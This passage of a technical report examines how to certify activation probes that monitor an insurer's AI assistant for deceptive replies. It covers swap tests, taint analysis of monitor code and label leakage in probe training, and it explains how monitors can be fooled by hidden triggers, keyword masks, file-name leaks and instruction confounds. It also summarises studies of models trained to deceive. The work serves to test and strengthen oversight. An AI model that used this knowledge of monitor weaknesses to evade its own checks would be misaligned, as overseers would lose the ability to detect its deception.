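With the original text, the mask selects positions 2 and 4. The average of 2 and 1 is 1.5, adding b gives 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73. With the replacement text, the mask selects positions 1 and 3. The average is −0.5, adding b gives −1, and the score is about 0.27. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags the original text but not the replacement, although the activations are identical.

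The channel claim is therefore false for this monitor, even though every number in the probe's sum came from an activation. An engineer who inspected only the probe would probably miss the problem, because the text affects an earlier step, the choice of which activations to add.

The engineers could fix this by choosing positions from the activations, for instance by keeping the highest-scoring ones. They could also declare the mask as a permitted input, move it into a, and hold it fixed during the swap. The monitor would then pass, but the claim would be weaker. The mask would resemble Rushby's Bypass, a second permitted route that needs its own justification. A mask over four words has 16 possible values, and a mask over a 19,200-token conversation could carry up to 19,200 bits about the text.

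A mask that marks only where the assistant's reply begins and ends reveals much less, and a monitor that scores only replies needs something like it. Permitting such a mask seems reasonable, as long as it is disclosed in the certificate.

### How much a clean result proves

One changed score disproves the channel claim, provided the score repeats when nothing changes. Unchanged scores are weaker evidence, but we can say how much weaker. Suppose a tester draws conversations and replacement texts at random, and let p be the probability that a random swap changes the score. If the n swaps are independent, the probability of seeing no changes at all is

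(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after n clean swaps, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, n clean swaps would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The bound is about 1% for 300 clean swaps and 0.3% for 1,000.

Even at a rate of 0.3%, replacement text would affect the score for 3,000 out of a million conversations. The 0.3% bound also applies only to the kind of swap that the tester sampled. A hundred swaps on each of ten conversations don't count as 1,000 independent swaps, because a fault may depend on the conversation.

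The main weakness of testing with random swaps is that they can miss rare triggers. Suppose the monitor reads the transcript only when it contains a certain policy number, which appears in one replacement text in 100,000. A thousand random swaps have about a 1% chance of including that number, and the tester would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. If someone deliberately hides a trigger, such as a long string of random characters, random swaps will practically never find it.

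A swap test that starts from stored activations never triggers the insurer's fallback, so the tester also has to delete some activation files. Swaps aimed at likely faults are worth adding to the random ones, for example with text that is unusually long, contains obvious keywords or has the opposite label. The 3/n formula doesn't apply to these swaps because they aren't random, but each can reveal a fault that random swaps would probably miss.

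### Length, timing and rounding

Some influences, such as the length of the text, are hard to place on either side of the boundary. A conversation of four tokens produces four activations per layer, so a monitor can get the length by counting them, without reading the transcript. That is allowed if the boundary defines a to include the number of activations. But the program might get the length from the transcript instead. Suppose the monitor above drops its mask and averages over all four tokens. The values of w·x add up to 2, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. If the program takes the length from a replacement text of eight tokens, it divides by eight, and the score falls to about 0.44. Only swaps between texts of different lengths can reveal this, though some may crash the program because the text and activations no longer line up.

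Text can also affect the monitor's output through timing. Suppose the system gives the monitor 50 milliseconds and treats a late score as no flag. If a text monitor shares the same processor, a long transcript may slow the probe enough that it misses the deadline. The text would then change the outcome without changing the probe's arithmetic. A tester should therefore count "no answer in time" as one of M's possible outputs and run the test under realistic load.

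Security definitions differ on whether a program may leak information through whether it finishes. Clarkson and Schneider note that one well-known definition allows this. Such a leak can reveal more than a single yes-or-no fact. For example, if a monitor reports a score after every token but hangs at the first keyword, the number of scores reveals the keyword's position, even though every reported score is correct.

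Rounding can also change a score, even when the input is the same. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, depending partly on what else is in the batch. A test that requires identical scores could therefore fail a monitor that never reads the text.

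The cleanest solution is to rerun the probe on stored activations with the order of addition and the random seed fixed. Eggert and van der Meyden describe the general approach, which represents the source of randomness as an extra participant in a deterministic system. Here the seed and the order of addition become part of e, and the tester keeps them the same in both runs.

If that isn't possible, the tester has to run each version many times and compare how often each score occurs. Comparing only the sets of possible scores is too weak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a more specific version of the system could always output the secret. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang explain in *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems* that noninterference also has several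 candidate definitions for systems with randomness.

Some testers may prefer to ignore score differences below, say, 0.000001. That is probably fine for most flags, but changing the text could still change the flag when the score is almost exactly at the threshold. A certificate that allows a tolerance should state it, because the monitor has then passed a weaker test than the formula requires.

### The model is not a downgrader

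Even a proof of the formula for every possible input would leave a more basic limit. A downgrader is supposed to withhold whatever the recipient shouldn't learn, but the model, which is the downgrader in this policy, passes on nearly all of the text through its activations.

For example, someone could build a monitor that uses SipIt to reconstruct the transcript from the activations and then searches the reconstruction for "our records indicate". This monitor would be a keyword search, but it would satisfy M(a, e) = M(a, e′) exactly, because it never opens the transcript file and replacing that file would change nothing. A linear probe that has learned to detect the same phrase would also pass.

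Goguen and Meseguer said at the outset that their approach does not cover people inferring forbidden information from information they are allowed to have, so this gap isn't a flaw in the mathematics. Rushby likewise separates the problem of making sure that messages go through Crypto and Bypass from the problem of what those components must do. A buyer of the encryption device can ask for evidence that Crypto encrypts, but the insurer can't ask for anything similar, because nobody designed its model to remove stock phrases from the activations.

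## Tracing text and labels through the code with taint analysis

A swap test can show that the text changes a monitor's score, but not which line of code introduces the text. Taint analysis can often find that line. It attaches a tag, or taint, to data from a chosen source, copies the tag to everything the program computes from that data, and raises an alarm if the tag reaches a place where it shouldn't be. For the insurer's monitor, the sources are the transcripts and the correct labels, and a tag that reaches the score triggers the alarm.

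### How tags spread

Dynamic taint analysis follows the tags while the program runs. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2010), in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, describe it as a policy with rules for introducing tags, passing them on and checking for them. Their main example protects a program from attackers who try to choose the instruction it runs next:

1. x := 2 × input
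2. y := 5 + x
3. jump to y

If the user enters 20, x becomes 40 and y becomes 45. The policy tags user input and the result of any operation that has a tagged operand, so the tag passes to x and then to y. Line 3 is the sink, where the policy checks for tags. Because y is tagged, the program halts instead of jumping.

One tag is enough for this example, but a monitor needs at least two because text and labels can reach the score by different routes. If a value tagged "text" is added to a value tagged "label", the sum carries both tags.

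A tracker can overtaint, tagging a value that doesn't derive from the source, or undertaint, failing to tag a value that does. Table lookups often force a choice between these errors. Suppose a user's input determines which entry a program reads from a table. The simple rule tags the result only if the stored entry was tagged, so an attacker can choose among untagged entries without setting off an alarm. A stricter rule also tags the result if the position came from a tagged value. But the network tool tcpdump uses the first byte of each packet to look up the right printing routine, so the stricter rule would raise an alarm in every non-trivial run, according to Schwartz and colleagues.

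Information can also flow through branches. In the program "if x = 1 then y := 1", y reveals something about x even though no arithmetic connects them. This is an implicit flow, while copying or calculating with a value is an explicit flow. To find implicit flows, an analysis has to consider the path that the program didn't take, but a dynamic tracker follows only the path taken. A common remedy is to give everything written inside a branch the tag of the branch's condition. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an AI agent's plan before the agent carries it out, uses this rule.

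### What a soundness theorem promises

Tagging the branches still isn't enough. Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues (2025), in *WANILLA*, give a five-line counterexample, which looks like this when adapted to a monitor:

1. clean := true, flag := true
2. if the text contains "our records indicate", then clean := false
3. if clean, then flag := false
4. return flag

If the phrase is present, line 2 changes "clean" inside a tagged branch, so "clean" gets a tag. The condition in line 3 is then false, so "flag" keeps its untagged value from line 1. If the phrase is absent, line 2 changes nothing, so "clean" stays untagged and line 3 sets "flag" to false in an untagged branch. The program returns an untagged value in both cases, even though that value is the result of a keyword search.

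Static analysis avoids this by examining the program without running it and reasoning about all inputs together. Scherer and colleagues' tool, Wanilla, does this for WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run in browsers and elsewhere. Where two branches rejoin, Wanilla compares the possible runs. If a variable differs between two runs and is tagged in either, Wanilla tags it. In the example, "clean" is therefore tagged after line 2 in every run, and so is "flag" after line 3.

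The comparison can also remove tags. If a program overwrites a stored transcript with zeros before the next step, the stored values are the same in every run, so they no longer need the tag.

Scherer and colleagues prove that the analysis is sound. If two runs of the program start with the same permitted inputs but different forbidden ones, and both finish, the analysis tags every memory location whose final value differs between them. An untagged score must therefore be the same in both runs. This establishes the channel claim, M(a, e) = M(a, e′), for every input at once, which no number of clean swaps could do.

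The theorem has limits that matter for a certificate:

- It assumes that the analysis models every instruction correctly and correctly identifies where branches split and rejoin.
- It depends on a policy, written by a person, that says which inputs are forbidden.
- It covers memory and visible events, but not how long the program takes, so a missed deadline could still leak information about the text.
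- It doesn't promise that every tag reflects a real flow, so a clean program may fail.

Scherer and colleagues tested Wanilla on 82 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). It was more precise than two existing analysers and missed less. They describe it as the first automatic, sound and fully static tool of its kind for WebAssembly. A typical monitor combines Python, numerical libraries and graphics-processor code, so a theorem covering all of it is probably a long way off. A theorem covering only the short program that computes the score from the saved activations is more realistic.

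### A monitor with three faults

The table below shows a version of the insurer's monitor with three deliberate faults. One job runs lines 1–4 and saves the activations, and a second job runs lines 5–11 and scores them. T marks data from the text, L data from the label, and A declared activations. The simple rules follow only explicit flows and lose tags on file names. The strict rules also cover lookups, branches and file names.

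| Line | Code | Simple rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `text, label = load_case(id)` | T; L | T; L |
| 2 | `acts = run_model(text)` | T | T |
| 3 | `path = label + "/" + id` | L | L |
| 4 | `save(path, acts)` | T | T, L |
| 5 | `text, path = load_text(id), find_file(id)` | T; none | T; L |
| 6 | `acts = retag(load(path))` | A | A, L |
| 7 | `keep = [i for i in range(len(text)) if text[i] in KEYWORDS]` | none | T |
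| 8 | `b = bias[folder(path)]` | none | L |
| 9 | `score = sigmoid(mean(w·acts[i] for i in keep) + b)` | A | A, T, L |
| 10 | `if 0.4 < score < 0.6: score = ask_monitor(PROMPT + text)` | A, or T if the call runs | A, T, L |
| 11 | `flag = score > 0.5` | A, or T if the call ran | A, T, L |

In the earlier four-word conversation, "Your claim was denied", line 7 keeps the second and fourth words, and with b = −0.5 the score is 0.73. The simple rules give the score only the tag A, so the monitor looks clean.

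The first fault is the mask in line 7, which selects tokens by searching the text for keywords. It produces a list containing only the positions 1 and 3, counted from 0. These numbers come from a counter, so no explicit flow connects them to the text. The strict rules add T because the program added the numbers to the list inside a branch that tested the text. A sound static analysis would also catch this fault.

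The second fault is the file name. Line 3 puts each file in a folder named "misleading" or "honest". The engineers tuned b separately for each folder, so line 8 effectively looks up the answer. If b is −0.5 for the misleading folder and −3 for the honest one, moving the same activations from the misleading folder to the honest one would lower the score from 0.73 to 0.18.

A tracker that tags only values in memory misses this, because the second job gets the name from a folder listing and starts without any tags. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, solves part of the problem by storing a tag with each file, so the tag survives between commands and sessions. But that tag describes the file's contents, so a tracker for this monitor would also have to tag folder listings. Static analysis can also miss the leak if the engineers analyse only the second job and declare file names harmless,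 even though the soundness theorem still holds. To catch it, they would have to analyse both jobs together, with a model of the file system, or treat every file name as forbidden.

The strict rules also produce a false alarm here. They put L on the activations in line 6 because the program found them through a path containing the label, even though the numbers in the file don't depend on the file's name. The L would stay even if the engineers replaced line 8 with a single fixed b. The easiest fix is to name files by ID alone, which removes both the leak and the false alarm.

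The third fault is the prompt in line 10, which sends the transcript of any borderline case to a language model. This is an explicit flow, so even the simple rules detect it, provided that the model's answer inherits the tags of its prompt. But they detect it only when line 10 makes the call, which doesn't happen here because a score of 0.73 isn't borderline. If the engineers repaired the mask by averaging over all four tokens, the same conversation would score 0.5, line 10 would make the call, and the alarm would go off. A static analysis covers both branches, so it would find the flow without a borderline conversation.

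Code written to deceive can defeat dynamic tracking, so a certifier who doesn't trust the code's author also needs to run the scoring job in isolation, with no access to transcripts or labels. Line 5 would then stop with an error because it couldn't load the text.

### Changing the tag at the reading point

Propagation rules can't supply the step in line 6. The model computes its activations from the text, so they carry T. Tagging individual words doesn't help much either, because attention mixes earlier tokens into later ones. By the end of a conversation, an activation carries the tags of nearly every word before it. Without line 6, every activation monitor would fail the check, even one with no side path, so the certifier could learn nothing from a failure.

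The function `retag` therefore replaces T with A at the point where the monitor reads the activations. Deciding when to remove a tag is a general problem that Schwartz and colleagues call taint sanitization, and they describe some good reasons to remove one. Programs often set a value to zero by computing a XOR a, and the result doesn't depend on a. The output of a cryptographic hash does depend on its input, but an attacker can't steer it to a chosen value, so some applications can treat it as untagged.

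Neither reason applies to activations. They depend on the text, and someone with the model's weights can often recover the text from them. Replacing T with A is therefore a decision to permit this route, not evidence that the activations contain no information about the wording. A certificate should state this decision and justify the assumptions behind it.

One assumption is that the retagged file contains only the declared activations. Engineers often save token IDs or the original string in the same file for convenience, and a function that retags the whole file would let these through. The function should accept only an array of the declared size from the declared layer, and the program should call it in only one place so a reviewer can check it.

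Another is that the model received only the intended input. Suppose a script built the test conversations and used the label to choose between an instruction to mislead and an instruction to be honest. Under the strict rules, the instruction carries L, and so do the activations. `retag` should change T but leave L alone, because the label did affect the model's input. If a person wrote the instructions by hand, however, the analysis would find no L, because no code connects them to the label.

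### Finer tracking through language models

Security researchers have the same problem when they track untrusted or confidential data through AI agents. The standard solution is to give a model's response the tags of everything in its prompt. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule and calls it sound but possibly too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes propagating such tags through language models as an open problem.

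Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, found a way to remove some tags safely. Suppose a model answers a question using one trusted and one untrusted document. Their method tests whether the same answer would be almost as likely without the untrusted document. If so, it reruns the model on the trusted document alone and returns the new answer tagged "trusted". The tag is correct even if the test is wrong, because the second run did not include the untrusted document.

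In a synthetic test with 14 documents, the method found exactly the right sets of tags for 86% of questions. On news articles, a more permissive tag was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions, and the smaller of two models found it for about 57% of those. In simulated agent conversations, the method improved the tag in at least 17 of the 20 cases where improvement was possible.

This idea has limited use for a monitor. If the insurer ran its model without the hidden system prompt, the new activations would not depend directly on it. But the assistant wrote its reply with the prompt in place, so the reply may still carry traces of it. Generating a new reply without the prompt would remove those traces, but the monitor would then be judging a different reply. The insurer also can't run the model without any text.

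*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much one part of a prompt affects an output. It adds small random noise to the vectors for that part and estimates, in bits, how much the next token reveals about the noise. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that, as the noise shrinks, the estimate falls below the true amount by at most a negligible error. On a benchmark of attacks on agents, the five tokens that *GIF* ranked as most influential separated successful attacks from other runs with an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the top five from an attention-based method.

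However, the guarantee covers only small changes around one prompt, while the channel claim is about replacing one conversation with another. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem: measures of this kind shrink in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen token. If a customer's message raises the probability of the model's answer to 99.9%, small changes to the message barely affect the answer, so the measured flow is close to zero even though the message determined the answer.

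Sightline, their alternative, uses attention. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that small changes to part of a prompt can affect a transformer's output only through attention to that part. But every part gets some attention, and they prove that low attention can't rule out a flow. They therefore train a classifier to judge which attention readings matter, and choose its threshold using labelled examples. With the threshold set to miss about 1% of real flows, Sightline removed 44–66% of the unnecessary tags, depending on the model. Only 12–14% of the inputs had no effect on the output, so that is roughly 5–9% of all tags. The 1% figure is an average over calls similar to the labelled examples, so it may not hold for unusual ones.

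None of these methods can replace the decision in line 6, because the T on the activations isn't a false alarm. They might help an engineer work out which words affected a particular score, but that bears on the content claim, and a low reading for a stock phrase wouldn't prove that the phrase had no effect on the score.

The same limit applies to Nimbus, a tool that estimates how much secret information an agent has leaked over a whole conversation. Chauhan and Revankar (2026) call it an "approximate neural analogue" of information-flow accounting in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*. Nimbus adds up a learned score for each turn and blocks the conversation when the total reaches a budget, which was 10 bits in their test. It detected 90% of the attacks in 50 synthetic conversations without blocking any harmless ones, while a text classifier that judged each turn separately detected 12%. But the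 score estimates a lower bound on the leakage, so a low total doesn't show that little has leaked. Most of the attacks it missed came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the budget.

Chauhan and Revankar also trained an activation probe to detect attempts to steal passwords and other credentials, and it reached an AUROC of 0.998. They caution that values this high in controlled experiments require careful checks for leakage.

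## Label leakage in the training and testing of probes

Even if the insurer's engineers fix all three faults in their code and prove the channel claim, the AUROC of 0.97 could be far too high. Labels may have reached the probe earlier, while the engineers were training it, choosing its settings or building its test set. The evaluation claim covers this kind of leakage, and most methods of checking for it come from other sciences that use machine learning.

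### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship won't hold in the cases the researchers want to make claims about, so the measured performance is usually too high. Their taxonomy has eight types, applied here to the insurer's monitor:

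| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The engineers report the AUROC on their training conversations. |
| Joint preprocessing | They rescale the activations using the average over all 1,000 conversations. |
| Joint feature selection | They pick the layer that best separates the test conversations. |
| Duplicates | The same conversation appears in training and in testing. |
| Illegitimate features | Every misleading conversation contains an instruction to mislead. |
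| Temporal leakage | They train on December's conversations and test on June's. |
| Dependent cases | One customer's conversations fall on both sides of the split. |
| Sampling bias | They drop the conversations that reviewers found hard to label. |

Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether patients took drugs for hypertension. That feature makes the prediction easy, but the prediction is useless for a new patient who hasn't been diagnosed.

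They found 22 papers, from 17 fields, that documented leakage in a total of 294 published papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, documenting leakage in 648 papers. These figures count only known cases, so they are weak evidence of how common leakage is. They are probably too low, because most of the reviews examined the papers but not the code.

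Leakage can also distort a comparison between two methods. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars and found leakage in every paper that claimed complex models outperformed logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better.

### Auditing the code

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily a program can appear to find a pattern in random data. In its example, each of 200 cases has 10,000 random numbers and one of two labels assigned at random, so no classifier should beat 50% accuracy on new cases. But the program picks the 25 numbers that best match the labels across all 200 cases before splitting the cases into training and test sets. The measured accuracy is 76%. Some of the 10,000 numbers match the labels by chance, and because the program chose them using every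 case, they match in the test set as well as the training set. Activations also contain thousands of numbers, and probe researchers often have only a few hundred labelled cases.

Their audit tool is a static analysis that distinguishes operations that treat each row separately from those that combine rows, such as taking an average. It then warns about three problems:

- The training and test sets share rows.
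- The training data contains information that the program computed from test rows.
- The program has evaluated on the same data repeatedly and has no fresh test set.

To measure the tool's accuracy, Yang and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen notebooks (files that mix code with its results) by hand. The tool could process 94 of them. It gave 41 warnings, 40 of them correct, but missed 19 of the 59 real problems. Its accuracy over all 282 yes-or-no judgements, three per notebook, was 92.9%. The human labeller also got seven notebooks wrong at first. When they ran the tool on 107,603 notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub, it gave at least one warning for 29.6% of them. The share was 20.9% for notebooks in popular repositories and 33.0% for student assignments. Since the tool missed about a third of the known problems, a clean report is fairly weak evidence that a notebook is free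 of them.

In *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025) try to prove that a program has no data leakage. They define a program's training and test data as independent if changing any one input row can change one or the other, but never both.

A program rescales four rows with the values 3, 9, 9 and 9 to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 1. It then uses the first two rows for training and the last two for testing. If the first value changes from 3 to 9, all four values are equal and the program rescales them to 0. The training data changes from (0, 1) to (0, 0), and the test data changes from (1, 1) to (0, 0). This is leakage, because a training value affects the test data. If the program splits the rows first and rescales each half separately, the same change affects only the training half.

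This is a relaxed form of noninterference. The channel claim fixes in advance which inputs must not affect the score. Here, which output is protected depends on the row. A row that affects the training data must not affect the test data, and vice versa.

Urban and colleagues proved their analysis sound for a small programming language, but their tool skips some features of Python. They tested it on 2,111 notebooks from four contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. They counted leaks per execution because the parts of a notebook can be run in different orders. The tool reported 27 leaks, and data scientists at Microsoft confirmed 25. Fifteen of these, in 11 notebooks, involved rows that were in both the training and test sets. In one case, the programmer added 1 to the end of the training range, which put a single row in both sets. The other ten, in five notebooks, came from preprocessing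 the training and test data together.

That is under 1% of the notebooks, whereas Yang and colleagues' tool warned of joint preprocessing in more than half of its Kaggle sample. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose two contests that need a lot of preprocessing, which may explain part of the difference. Urban and colleagues checked only the alarms their tool raised, so the number of leaks it missed is unknown. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often probe code leaks.

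Both tools also leave out leaks that depend on what the data mean, such as a feature that reveals the label or related cases on both sides of the train-test split. A probe can therefore pass either audit and still have an inflated score.

### How probes get the answers

Suppose the engineers write one misleading and one honest reply to each customer question, then have a language model reword every reply. A random split will often put one version of a reply in training and the other in testing. If a misleading reply quotes a false deductible of $900, the probe can learn to associate that figure with the label "misleading" and recognise it in the test, so the score overstates how well the probe would do on replies to new customers. Separating a misleading reply from its honest partner can instead lower the score, because the two share most of their content but have opposite labels. A probe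 that has memorised the content of one will tend to mislabel the other.

The engineers may also try every layer and report the best test result. If a probe is useless at all 80 layers of a model, and the test set has 50 misleading and 50 honest conversations, each layer's AUROC will vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of the 80 would average about 0.64 if the layers were independent, but less in practice because neighbouring layers are similar. With 500 conversations of each kind, the best would average only about 0.54 even if the layers were independent, so this leak matters most for small test sets.

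Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this leakage by choosing layers on held-out training data. For two of Apollo Research's probes, this method would have selected layers 4 and 5, which are unusually early. They instead used a separate role-play dataset to choose layers 22 and 36 for those two, and they acknowledge that this gave the probes an advantage. Rescaling activations with the average over all conversations, including the test conversations, is usually a milder fault because it uses the test activations but not their labels.

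A more serious leak occurs when an example's source dataset predicts its label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious requests using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could do well by learning, for example, that prompts formatted like Enron emails are harmless. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from features of the activations with 96.6% accuracy. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes meant to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test. The probes mostly responded to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts.

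Labels can also come from a language model that judges the same text. If the insurer's judge tends to call a reply misleading when it contains "our records indicate", the probe will learn to do the same and will score well for it on a test set labelled by that judge. Kapoor and Narayanan class a poor stand-in for the target as a data-quality problem, not leakage, but the effect on the reported score is the same. Von Klinski and colleagues also used a judge, and one of them checked the examples they kept by hand. But they kept only questions where all three of their models gave clear-cut answers, so their scores don't cover borderline replies.

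### When the instruction is the label

The hardest leak to remove comes from how researchers get a model to deceive. In Apollo's training pairs, the label records only whether the model was told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The probe reads only the statement that follows the instruction, but the model's activations on that statement still carry information about the instruction.

The word "whale" starts from the same vector in both versions of a statement, and attention is the only step that brings in information from other tokens. The two prompts differ only in the instruction, so any difference between the two "whale" vectors must come from the instruction, either directly or through words in between that already carry information from it. Everything that separates the two classes in the training data therefore comes from the instruction.

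The probe may still detect more than the word "dishonest". The model may turn the instruction into something like an intention to deceive, which might also be present when it deceives without being told to. The intention and the instruction always occur together in the training pairs, so those pairs can't show which one the probe detects.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how well a pure instruction detector would do as a lie detector. Let h be the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction, and d the share under the deceptive one. If both instructions are equally common, the instruction matches the label "the model lied" in this share of cases:

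½[(1 − h) + d]

If the model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 80% under the deceptive one, a probe that detects only which instruction was given could classify 87.5% of responses correctly, assuming equal numbers under each. In one control, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value, so none of them could be a lie. Probes applied only to the tokens of these responses could still identify the preceding instruction.

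Natarajan and colleagues favour the view that probes detect intention. They found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, and the choice of factual training data only 2.5%. They argue that changing the prompt, for example from an outright lie to a white lie, changes the type of deceptive intent, while changing the facts does not. But a probe that detected only the instruction would show much the same pattern, because only the prompt contains the leaked label.

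Cases where the model disobeys could help decide between these readings. If a probe detects intent, it should score a false answer above a true one even when both follow a deceptive instruction. Jayabahu tried this in a simple game, testing each probe on a wording of the instruction that was left out of its training. Only two of the five wordings produced enough true and false answers to compare. The AUROCs for those two were 0.607 and 0.080, so the probes did not consistently rank lies above honest answers. This is evidence against the intention reading, but two results from one game don't settle it.

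Von Klinski and colleagues had models play characters such as a flat-earther, and compared the characters' false answers with true answers from a default assistant. In this setup, the prompt alone predicts the label. They then placed the true answers after the character's prompt as well, so that the prompt no longer predicted the label. One probe, trained on instructed honesty and deception, reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" Its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUROC of a probe trained on honest and dishonest answers under the same prompt barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

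The instruction alone can't explain the drop. In the second test, the true answers also break character and are less likely under the prompt, and either fact could mislead a probe. Another probe with almost the same training data as Apollo's fell only from 0.921 to 0.824. The probe that held steady had an AUROC of just 0.032 when the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it, so it still tracked compliance even though its makers had removed one giveaway.

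An instruction to deceive can be a legitimate feature. If the insurer wants to catch staff who tell the assistant to mislead customers, the instruction will be present in real use and is good evidence. But if it wants to catch an assistant that misleads customers without being told to, the instruction is an illegitimate feature, like the hypertension drugs. A certificate therefore has to state which kind of deception the monitor is meant to catch before anyone can judge whether its test leaked the label.

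### Breaking the link between instruction and label

The most direct remedy is to include training examples in which the instruction and the label disagree. Jayabahu's game shows why this helps. A model receives a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so a "truth probe" trained only on allies is the same as a "prescribed-answer probe". With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1.

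Jayabahu applied such a probe to a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward to deceive rivals. At the last layer, its average AUROC for truth was 0.006, so it ranked the prescribed answers almost perfectly. Probes trained on allies and rivals together got 1.000 for truth, but they also had about twice as many training examples, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the text.

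Von Klinski and colleagues similarly included training examples in which a system prompt requires the wrong answer, the response gives either the right or the wrong one, and the label records whether that answer is correct. The resulting probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. They still expect to find other confounders. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for known confounders, but only 0.171 when both answers shared a prompt.

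This remedy requires labelled examples of deception that don't depend on the instruction. Inserting answers the model didn't choose is easy, but the model may process them differently from its own lies. A developer whose model has never been caught deceiving may have no natural examples.

### Splitting by group and by dataset

Splitting the data by group keeps related cases from appearing in both the training and test sets. The engineers give every conversation a group number, shared by all rewordings of a reply, the honest reply paired with it and any other conversation with the same customer. They then assign whole groups to training or testing. The groups can be hard to identify because two replies might come from the same template or employee without any record of it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the general problem as hard for this reason.

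Grouping does not stop the instruction to mislead from revealing the label. Each group contains one conversation with the instruction and one without, so the instruction appears in both the training and test sets however the engineers split the groups. They could also reserve some wordings of the instruction for the test set, but a probe could still rely on the meaning that all the wordings share.

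A stricter test leaves out whole datasets. Fomin trained a probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.912 with datasets left out, compared with 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which tests on random fifths of the data. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four models. Official test sets came from the same sources as the training data, so they didn't reveal the gap, and the AUROC on them was 0.997.

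Some of that gap may not be leakage. A new dataset may contain new kinds of attack, which would be harder for any detector. Fomin's combined score also ranks outputs from several separately trained probes together, and their scales may differ. But datasets with both malicious and benign prompts still had a 12.5-point accuracy gap, so the problem isn't limited to datasets with only one label. Reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets did not close the gap.

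AUROC can't be computed on a dataset that contains only attacks, because it has no benign prompts to rank them against. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) therefore ranks the attacks in each left-out dataset against one shared pool of benign prompts. It also reports the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate, which is closer to how a monitor would run. But the attacks and the benign pool still come from different sources, so a difference in style can affect the ranking. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

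Holding out one dataset for testing wouldn't help either if every dataset used the same method to elicit deception. The insurer could collect misleading conversations from ten teams, and all of them could still contain an instruction to mislead.

### Frozen thresholds, shuffled labels and control tasks

Suppose engineers set the threshold at the sixth-highest score among their 500 honest test conversations. Five conversations score higher, so the engineers report a false-positive rate of 1%, whatever the probe detects. On new honest conversations of the same kind, the rate would average about 1.2%, and it could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.3%. If they choose the threshold before looking at the test set, the test gives an unbiased estimate of the rate, though a rough one with only 500 conversations. The estimate won't hold if real conversations differ from those in the test.

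Freezing the whole probe also matters when researchers compare conditions. Jayabahu gave one model 14 system prompts. A single frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on rivals, while probes retrained for each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On their own, the retrained probes' scores might suggest that some prompts made the model hide the truth. For one prompt, both probes had perfect accuracy on allies, but on the same rival cases the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Good results on ordinary validation data therefore can't show which of two probes will work on deception.

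Shuffling the labels is an easy way to check the rest of the pipeline. The engineers assign the labels to conversations at random, repeat every step including the choice of layer, and score the probe against the shuffled labels. Over many shuffles, the average AUROC should be close to 0.5. Yang and colleagues' example uses random labels from the start, so its 76% accuracy shows the fault. The engineers have to shuffle the labels before any other step, because choosing the layer with the true labels would hide the leak.

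The shuffled-label check can't detect a giveaway that depends on the true labels. After shuffling, the instruction to mislead is about equally common under both labels, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 even though the real score depended on that instruction. The check can also miss reworded copies of a reply if each copy gets its own random label. The engineers should instead give all copies of a reply the same random label, so that a probe that memorises replies will score above 0.5 with a random split but not with a grouped one.

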